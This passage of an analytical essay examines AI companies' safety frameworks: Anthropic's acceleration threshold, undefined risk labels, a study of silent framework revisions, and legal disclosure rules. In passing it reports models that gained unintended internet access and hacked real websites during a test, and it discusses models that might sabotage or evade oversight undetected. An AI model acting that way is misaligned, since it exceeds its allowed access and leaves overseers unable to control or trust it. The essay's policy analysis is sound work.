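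But outsiders have almost no way to check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of how future models would perform but could not share them because Anthropic had redacted them. As of 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed the company only through its safety publications would have seen the system card's "not met" and could easily have missed the filing.

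### How much of the change was progress?

Anthropic judged the threshold "not crossed" in February and "met" in November, partly because the threshold's text had changed. In February, Anthropic was deciding whether one model could do an entry-level researcher's job. In November, it was deciding whether the company's progress had doubled or soon would. The change in verdict therefore doesn't measure how far AI advanced in those nine months.

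The definition had been the same since July, so it can't explain what happened between August and November, but the measurements did change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the index's estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9 times. It also notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Including more models changed the measurement, but those models were also real evidence that AI was improving faster.

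AI progress is probably a large part of the explanation. METR ruled out computing power as the cause of the acceleration, which it found in several kinds of evidence. The result also surprised some informed people. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Still, the final change from "less than a factor of 2" to "met" may reflect how Anthropic applied the definition more than new progress. Its private estimate in August was already just under two, and METR's estimate for October was about two. The estimates used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but neither is clearly above two. If Anthropic had asked in August whether it expected progress to double soon, it might already have answered yes. Four days before Anthropic did, Cotra concluded from METR's public report that the threshold had been met. The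 redacted forecasts could show that something important changed after August, but outsiders can't tell.

### What Anthropic had to do next

Because ASL-4 security was no longer required, only the research and reporting plans in Anthropic's current policy applied once the threshold was met. Anthropic told investors that further reports would follow.

In the filing, Anthropic warned that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility" over processes that then become hard for people to understand and control. It plans to log all critical AI development, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. This addresses the problem directly, but only if people can trust the AI systems that search the logs. Anthropic also plans alignment assessments that examine models' internal workings, and it wants its own testers to find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty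 programmes, who earn rewards for reporting flaws.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has two critical levels for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it. The acceleration level once gave "e.g. 2x" as an example of a substantial speed-up, but the company later removed the example. It was never a strict limit, and METR's estimates show how hard it would be to apply a limit of exactly two. But without the example, Google DeepMind could look at a result like METR's and decide that twice the old pace was not yet substantial, and readers would have no figure to cite in challenging that decision. The dispute over Anthropic's 1.97 was possible only because Anthropic's policy contained a number.

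Google DeepMind has not reported reaching either level. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, reports that the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "CCL not reached". As of October 2026, FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report reaching at least one of them before the end of 2027.

OpenAI's tiers for self-improvement use both ideas that Anthropic separated in April. The High tier measures productivity. A model reaches it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

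The second route to Critical measures progress and is far more demanding than Anthropic's measure. In the formula with equal weights, progressing five times as fast through labour alone would take 25 times the labour, while progressing twice as fast would take four times. A company moving at the pace METR found at Anthropic would be well short of this threshold, although its models might already qualify as High. OpenAI first placed a model in a Critical tier in September 2026, for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement.

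## What "low risk" and "moderate confidence" mean to writers and readers

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses confidence labels to describe the danger that remains despite its safeguards. These labels are phrases such as "very low risk" or "moderate confidence" that state how likely or certain something is. Capability thresholds have written definitions, but confidence labels often don't, so their meaning depends on the scale the writer had in mind and the one the reader assumes. If either person's idea of "very low" shifts, the label's meaning changes, but a redline won't show the change because the wording is the same.

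### Anthropic's ratings from 2025 to August 2026

Since a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic has rated the risk that its models will undermine the work of the organisations that use them, including Anthropic.

| Report | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
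| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | "low" |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concluded that the risk had risen but still called it "very low". The company warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, but it didn't state the size of the increase in that conclusion. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 would fit the wording, and so might a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

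Anthropic changed its label from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz describes a test in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. The company thought its argument still supported "very low", but it chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain.

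The two ratings also cover different harms. In February, Anthropic included harm from models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". Mowshowitz notes that the August version excludes honest mistakes, and objects that most of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face breach was incidental. The rating went up while the category got narrower, so nobody can work out the change in risk by comparing the two labels.

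Anthropic's February report gave two labels for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible" in a table, then wrote underneath that risks were "low" for all four of its categories. In August it raised its estimate, but not above "low", so only readers who remembered the table would see a new label.

At least one careful reader seems to have confused "very low" with "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that two of the four ratings rose and that the risk from automated research stayed at "low", although it was "very low" in the February table.

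Anthropic raised the weapons estimate after finding a gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so it already existed when Anthropic wrote the February report. At least part of the increase was therefore a correction to the earlier estimate rather than a response to a danger that arose later.

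### How people read probability words

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national intelligence estimates, found in 1951 that people took the same phrase to mean very different odds. His office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind, and Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence, and their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

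Kent proposed giving each phrase a range of probabilities. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. The United Nations' climate panel and the American intelligence agencies later adopted their own scales. The American one is in *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), the agencies' standard for written analysis.

| Phrase | UN climate panel | US intelligence agencies |
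|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst, but not to a climate scientist who follows the definitions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when a published scale defines them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors meant. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended, even among those who had its table of definitions. Putting the numbers beside the words in each sentence worked better than providing the table. Budescu, Por,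 Broomell and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages.

*Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with 924 participants, using the US intelligence community's scale of probability phrases. Without guidance, people's interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time on average. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when readers pointed at the phrase, made no substantial difference. Putting the range in brackets after the phrase raised the figure to 66%, but people still misread about a third of the phrases.

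The event being described also affects how people read these words. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base Rate Effects on the Interpretations of Probability and Frequency Expressions*, found that people take it to mean a lower probability when the event is rare. An AI catastrophe would be severe and without precedent, so these experiments don't show whether readers would take "very unlikely" to mean a higher or lower probability than usual.

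### What the words could mean in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic gave no probabilities for the four ratings in its February table. It also did not say whether "very low but not negligible" is worse than "very low", though the wording suggests it is. It had explained the longer phrase in words in the 2025 pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the explanation, which says that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that would "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe but leaves readers to decide what counts as significant.

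The percentage in the February section on sabotage measures the size of the harm. Anthropic was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, for example from 10% to 15%. The rating is about how likely the sabotage is, and it has no number.

The table also gives no time period. A 1% risk per year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, and some readers would call only the 1% risk very low. The table has only one label for the two kinds of risk Anthropic assesses: the risk its own models add to what other developers' models already pose, and the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

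The missing numbers matter because Anthropic draws a practical conclusion from the ratings. It wrote in February that, "with this in mind", its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Different readers could take "very low" to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of a global catastrophe or a 1 in 100 chance. The second carries a hundred times the expected harm, so a benefit that outweighs the first may not outweigh the second.

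In August, Anthropic broke its misalignment argument into a series of claims, which makes it much easier to see where the rating comes from. The headings use "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "likely", again without percentages. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and undetected. Another is that if they do, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

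Neither official scale in the table above includes "somewhat likely", but reading it as "likely" allows a rough calculation:

chance that the misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to prevent the harm = chance that it exists × chance that prevention fails.

On the American scale, this probability is between 1% (5% × 20%) and 9% (20% × 45%). On the climate panel's scale, it is at most 3.4% (10% × 34%). These figures don't account for the chance that the misalignment would never lead to a catastrophe, and Anthropic probably has much smaller numbers in mind. But a reader who used the official American definitions could conclude that something Anthropic considers part of a very low risk has a 9% chance of happening.

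Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". How strongly they support it together depends on how much they overlap. Suppose we start from even odds, and each "unlikely" claim alone lowers the chance to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" claim to 40%. If the four are independent, the odds multiply to 1/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/36, a chance of just under 3%. If all four rest on the same observation, together they are no stronger than the strongest one alone, and the chance stays at 20%.

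Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic concedes many of its claims would fail if its models could evade oversight undetected. He also notes that Anthropic rates one part of the total risk, the risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, as "low". If "low" is a step above "very low", a total that includes this part can't be "very low", with or without extra caution.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's claim that it is somewhat likely to prevent harm from widespread misalignment, because harm from undetected misalignment is hard to prevent. But he adds that "somewhat likely" is "not that likely", so it is hard to tell how far apart he and Anthropic are. If Anthropic had given a probability, such as 60%, he could have answered with his own, such as 20%.

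### Likelihood and confidence

In the American intelligence standard, likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. Someone can put the chance of a fair coin landing heads at 50% with high confidence. The same person might also give a player in a tennis match between two strangers a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence. The standard bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

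In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" and said it had moderate confidence that Opus 4 lacked coherent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. A reader who takes moderate confidence to mean a 75% chance would infer a 25% chance that this was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a very low risk unless other barriers would stop the model. Under the intelligence standard, however, moderate confidence would mean only that the evidence was decent but incomplete, not that the judgment had a particular probability of being right.

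In February 2026, Anthropic stated its uncertainty separately from its risk rating when it rated novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it instead gave misalignment a higher risk rating because it was uncertain.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argues that when an argument puts the chance of a disaster very low, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the estimate. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it is flawed. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. If incidents like those of 2026 raise the chance of a flaw to 30%, the overall risk rises to about 1.6%, even though the models haven't changed.

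If the label stands for the overall risk, Anthropic was right to raise it, and Mowshowitz also thought "low" was the better rating. But readers can't tell from the single word whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less sure of its argument. Better safeguards would address the first problem, and better evidence would address the second.

### Agreeing with a rating but not with its support

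METR has reviewed several of these ratings and has been more satisfied with Anthropic's conclusions than with the reasoning behind them. In its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) criticized the strength of the reasoning and disagreed most with the assessment of the model's alignment.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February section on automated research. It agreed that the risk was "very low" but considered the evidence Anthropic had presented "inadequate to establish this". METR pointed to flaws in Anthropic's staff survey and to its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, but METR still found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

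METR reached the same answer as Anthropic, but partly on different evidence, which came from its own tests and the model's public record. A headline reporting only that they agreed would be accurate but would leave out this difference. Readers who relied on Anthropic's argument would have been right by luck, and they could be wrong about the next model if they relied on the same argument again.

Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so the public can't build up a record of what that model does or fails to do. When a model stays inside the company, outsiders depend much more on the published argument and on whatever access Anthropic gives reviewers.

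In October, METR published a review of the August misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The October review was a weaker check on the rating than the one in May, when METR could also cite its own tests.

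People can also agree on a label more easily than on a number. METR might put a risk at 1 in 10,000 and Anthropic might put it at 1 in 100, and both could sincerely call it very low. Their reviews would show no disagreement about the rating, even though Anthropic thought a catastrophe was a hundred times as likely as METR did.

### How to score a label

Researchers can find out what a label means in practice by collecting many forecasts that carry it and counting how many come true. If an agency calls 200 events "unlikely" and 60 of them happen, the rate is 30%, which fits the American intelligence scale. If only 16 happen, the rate is 8%, and the agency has been using "unlikely" for events that its own scale would call "very unlikely". Repeating the count every few years would reveal drift that comparing texts could not.

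*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts' probabilities matched events well, and their main error was underconfidence. So experts can use probabilities consistently on difficult political questions, at least when they make many forecasts and eventually learn the outcomes.

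Even a label without a number can fail part of this test. If events that a company calls "very unlikely" happen more often than those it calls "unlikely", its labels rank the events in the wrong order, whatever percentages it had in mind.

The method does not work for catastrophes. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If each report covered a separate period with a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would be a 5% chance of getting through about 300 periods without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per period was below 1% would therefore take 75 to 150 years without a catastrophe. The models and safeguards would change many times before then, so the early periods would be weak evidence about the risk in later ones. Two periods without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that the risk is low, because even if it were 10% per period, both would pass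 without one 81% of the time.

A developer could instead make forecasts about more frequent events that its rating depends on.

| What the rating depends on | Event to forecast |
|---|---|
| Monitoring catches harmful behaviour | A later search of old records finds a serious incident that monitoring missed |
| Weapons filters cover the use they are supposed to cover | An audit finds conversations that the filters did not check |
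| Assessments find the important kinds of misalignment | Testers find a new kind in a model that has already passed an assessment |

Anthropic's two unpleasant surprises of 2026 fit the first two rows. If it had put the chance of finding a major gap in its filters by August at 5%, readers could now count one forecast against it, though a single miss could be bad luck. But if Anthropic made 60 forecasts a year at 5% each, about three of the events should happen. If 12 did, readers could tell within a year that the company was too optimistic about its safeguards.

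A developer could make its record look good by choosing easy questions, so outsiders would need some say in what it forecasts. Even a good record would be limited evidence about catastrophes, since a company might predict gaps in its filters well and still misjudge a kind of failure that has never happened. A bad record would be more informative, because a developer that is often surprised by what its monitoring missed has a weak basis for calling a catastrophe "very unlikely" on the grounds that its monitoring would have caught the warning signs.

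## How much the frameworks have changed and how much was announced

Readers can find reworded thresholds by comparing two versions of a framework, but few do, because the documents are long and developers usually publish their own account of what changed. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much those accounts leave out.

### How the study worked

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each changelog, redline or announcement. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks, 19 times in all. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions in detail and identified 710 commitments. A commitment is a statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly, so both "we must" and "we may" count.

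When a developer updates its framework, it can keep, strengthen, weaken or remove a commitment, add a new one, or move an old one to a companion document or a list of recommendations. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what happens in response to a result. For example, changing "will" to "aim to" is material, but a rewording that is equally binding is not.

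For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone who read only the developer's account would learn.

| Code | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's changelog states that its response to high risk went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | The subject, but not the direction or substance | Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence"; its reviews went from every six months to every twelve |
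| Silent | Nothing | OpenAI's changelog has twelve items, and none mentions the loss of its commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" |

### The silent revision rate

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways:

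strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

The lenient rate suits a reader who only wants to know which parts of a framework to reread, and the strict rate suits one who relies on the account to learn whether a promise got weaker.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
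| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (a South Korean internet company), 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

These figures leave out the worst record and the best. xAI's four unexplained revisions contained 88 material changes. Counting all of those as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced one of these five revisions, version 3.1, and found five material changes. The redline marked all five changes, but the two prose summaries published with it fully announced only three. If the other four redlined revisions were about as small, including all five revisions would lower the strict rate to about 60%.

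The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. Suppose a developer changes three safeguard rules in one section and announces one of them. Two of the three changes are silent if we count by rule, but none is if we count by section, because the developer announced a change in that section. Zhu also counted by section, which gave a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. Counting by rule is more useful for someone who cares about a particular tier, since a single rule can determine how the developer treats a model.

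In other ways the coding is generous to developers. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic announced only that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", but Zhu codes the change as announced because the dropped commitment belongs to that class. Someone who read only the announcement would not have learned that Anthropic had dropped the commitment on weights.

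A full redline is the only format that clearly worked, and longer accounts don't seem to help much. Anthropic's account of that rewrite has more than 14,000 words, yet it leaves out 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The evidence for itemised lists is also thin, because the number of items per change has almost no relation to the strict rate across the eight revisions. Zhu argues that listing more items helps, and compares OpenAI's twelve items for 42 changes with Microsoft's six for 21. But both companies listed the same number of items per change, and OpenAI's strict rate is still 29 points lower.

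### Who did the coding

Claude did the first round of coding under Zhu's direction, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. Claude models also did the repeat coding, so no second person has coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own revisions. The coding shows no obvious favouritism, since the strict rate is 62% for Anthropic and 66% for the other companies, but human coders would be a much better check. Zhu has released the materials they would need.

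When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu decided that many supposedly silent changes were partly announced. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how vague a mention can be and still count. In a smaller sample, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether an account mentioned a change at all, but only 76% of the time on which of the three codes applied.

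No developer or outside researcher appears to have published a reply to the study. Zhu has promised to correct any code that a developer shows to be wrong.

### Weaker commitments

Across all twelve revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (75%). The 230 include changes that weakened a commitment in some ways and strengthened it in others. If all of those were counted as strengthening, the share would be 58%.

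The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, weakened commitments make up only about 48% of all material changes. This count can also mislead, because a company that dropped a promise to pause and added five reporting duties would appear to have become stricter. According to these figures, developers weakened most of the existing commitments they changed, but it isn't possible to tell from the counts whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

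Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one, at least on the strict measure.

| | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes with an account | 187 | 54 |
| Silent or partly announced (strict) | 130 (70%) | 28 (52%) |
| Silent (lenient) | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |

On the lenient measure, the gap nearly disappears, and chance could easily explain what remains. So developers mentioned the subject about equally often whether a commitment got stronger or weaker, but they were more likely to leave the direction or substance of the change unclear when the commitment got weaker.

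Even the strict gap depends heavily on one revision. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. Without that revision, the gap falls from about 18 percentage points to about nine.

A change can go unannounced without anyone meaning to hide it. People who write changelogs tend to describe the themes they had in mind, and can easily leave out the individual commitments under each theme. Zhu links this explanation to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, but points out that it doesn't explain why weakenings would be harder to see. Organisations may describe what they add more readily than what they loosen, perhaps because the staff who write the changelog championed the additions. But the gap is so fragile that there may be less to explain than the headline figures suggest.

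### Changes to the categories themselves

Many of these changes don't affect risk categories. For example, Microsoft halved the frequency of its reviews, which weakened a commitment but didn't change its tiers. Governance rules like this one are the largest of Zhu's nine groups. Three other groups come closest to covering a category's definition, test and consequence.

| Kind of commitment | Material changes with an account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
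|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers and thresholds | 60 | 60% | 18% |
| Test methods | 58 | 72% | 41% |
| Consequences of a result | 57 | 53% | 28% |

Developers at least mentioned more than four in five changes to triggers and thresholds, a higher share than for any other group of changes. But for about two in five, they named only the subject, not what had changed. When Google DeepMind dropped the example of a doubling from its AI research threshold, it said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic announced its new schedule for Risk Reports but didn't mention that it had stopped requiring a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

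Test methods have the highest rates of the three groups, as we would expect if tests are easy to change without anyone noticing. But the groups are small, and Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences between them.

Zhu compares framework texts and leaves out system cards, so the study can't detect when a company replaces a test or reinterprets its framework without changing the wording. A company with a silent revision rate of zero could therefore still have changed what its tiers mean.

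Even copies of a framework with the same version number can have different text. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Most of these edits corrected spelling, links or formatting, but Meta made two material changes to version 1.1 of its framework within two months of publishing it. It narrowed the scope so that the framework no longer covered models that only matched the frontier. It also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" as the trigger for withholding a model.

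### What the law requires when a framework changes

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers of frontier models to explain some revisions to their frameworks. Its main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The European Union's rules are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

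| | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that it isn't following it |
| Which revisions need an explanation | "Material" modifications | All updates |
| What the company must provide | The new text and a justification, within 30 days | A changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed, with a version number and date |
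| Who sees the full text | The public, apart from redactions that the company must describe and justify | The EU's AI Office, within five business days of the company approving it |

Under the EU code, the public gets only a summary of a framework, and only where publishing the summary is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials may therefore be able to compare two full versions of a framework when outside researchers can't.

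Neither set of rules requires a company to list each change, although Zhu proposes requiring this. A company could probably satisfy both with one honest paragraph about making its safeguards more flexible. SB 53 also doesn't define "material modification", so a company that narrows a threshold and considers the edit a clarification may conclude that it doesn't have to justify it.

Zhu found that the share of changes left unannounced did not fall after SB 53 took effect. By the strict measure, it was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed since. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, and some of the later changes may have been harder to summarise.

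It is also unclear which documents the law covers. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules in May, while describing its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that Anthropic has put its detailed promises in a voluntary document and only thin ones in the legally binding one. If that is right, Anthropic could rewrite a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy without having to justify the change under Californian law.

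Anthropic has carried some changes over from its main policy to its compliance framework. It revised the AI research threshold in the compliance framework on 24 July 2026, 16 days after making the change in its main policy. In March, it revised the compliance framework's risk tiers in all four risk categories to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but the changelog entry doesn't describe what changed. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework, so readers can't work out the changes by comparing versions.

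### What scoring and monitoring can show

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, partly because thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

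Scoring can show that a threshold was vague from the start, which a comparison of versions would miss if the wording stayed the same. But scores go out of date quickly, and six of the twelve companies have revised their frameworks since the study appeared. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without clear justification, but warned that outsiders can't easily tell such cases from legitimate adaptation when companies don't publish changelogs with reasons.

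Repeated scoring shows a trend, but an overall grade can hide an important change. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Yet Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the company climbed from sixth place to fourth. The grade also covers areas such as current harms and information sharing, so progress there can outweigh a weaker pledge.

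The Midas Project, a nonprofit, instead tracks companies continuously. Its Watchtower website logs edits to their safety policies, including unannounced ones, and cases in which it believes a company broke its own rules. These cases can show that a rule's meaning has changed even though its text has not. For example, Gallagher reports that a week after xAI set its 50% limit on the MASK dishonesty benchmark in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding, and on that reading the limit covered fewer models than most readers would have assumed.

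A similar dispute concerns when Google DeepMind must run new tests. Its framework calls for them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, the company updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It first told The Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated mode had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

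The group's most serious allegation is that OpenAI broke SB 53 that same month. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that The Midas Project interpreted this rating as requiring safeguards against deceptive or rogue behaviour by the model, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. OpenAI says the safeguards apply only if a High model can also act on its own over long periods, and that it has no robust way to test for this ability.

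Whichever reading is right, OpenAI settled what a High rating requires in a report on a single model, so comparing framework versions would not have revealed the decision. The Midas Project noticed it, but its cases can't show how common such episodes are, because it doesn't count the releases in which a company applied its rules as most readers would expect. The cases also depend on the group's own reading of the text. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both examined the OpenAI case and concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, but Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a company releases the model.

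## What happened to public alert scales for terrorism, pandemics and famine

Public bodies have used alert scales through real emergencies, so we know much more about how these scales fail than about how AI risk tiers fail. The table divides three of these scales into the same five parts as an AI risk category.

| Part | US terrorism colours, 2002–2011 | Pandemic influenza phases, 2009 | Famine classification |
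|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Green, blue, yellow, orange, red | Phases 1 to 6 | Phases 1 to 5; Phase 5 is Famine |
| Definition | "Low", "general", "significant", "high" or "severe" risk | Phase 6: outbreaks in communities in at least two world regions | Numerical thresholds for hunger, malnutrition and deaths |
| Test | Officials' reading of intelligence | Reports of confirmed outbreaks | Surveys, screening and death records |
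| Standard of proof | None published | Clear evidence of sustained spread | Two defined grades of evidence |
| Consequence | Whatever each agency had planned | National pandemic plans and some vaccine contracts | None that is automatic |

### The American terrorism colours

Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States introduced a colour scale for the risk of terrorism. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) defined orange, labelled High, as a "high risk of terrorist attacks" and red, labelled Severe, as a "severe risk". These definitions mostly repeated the labels. The directive used "risk" to cover both the probability of an attack and its gravity, so orange could mean that a small attack was likely or that an enormous one was possible.

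Officials had to consider whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific or imminent, and how bad the consequences would be. The directive gave no rule for combining these factors and called for "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation". Shapiro and Cohen, two political scientists who studied the system in 2007, point out that a government plan from January 2001 had been more specific, describing the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each level of alert.

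GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not documented how it assessed intelligence or decided to change the terrorism alert level.

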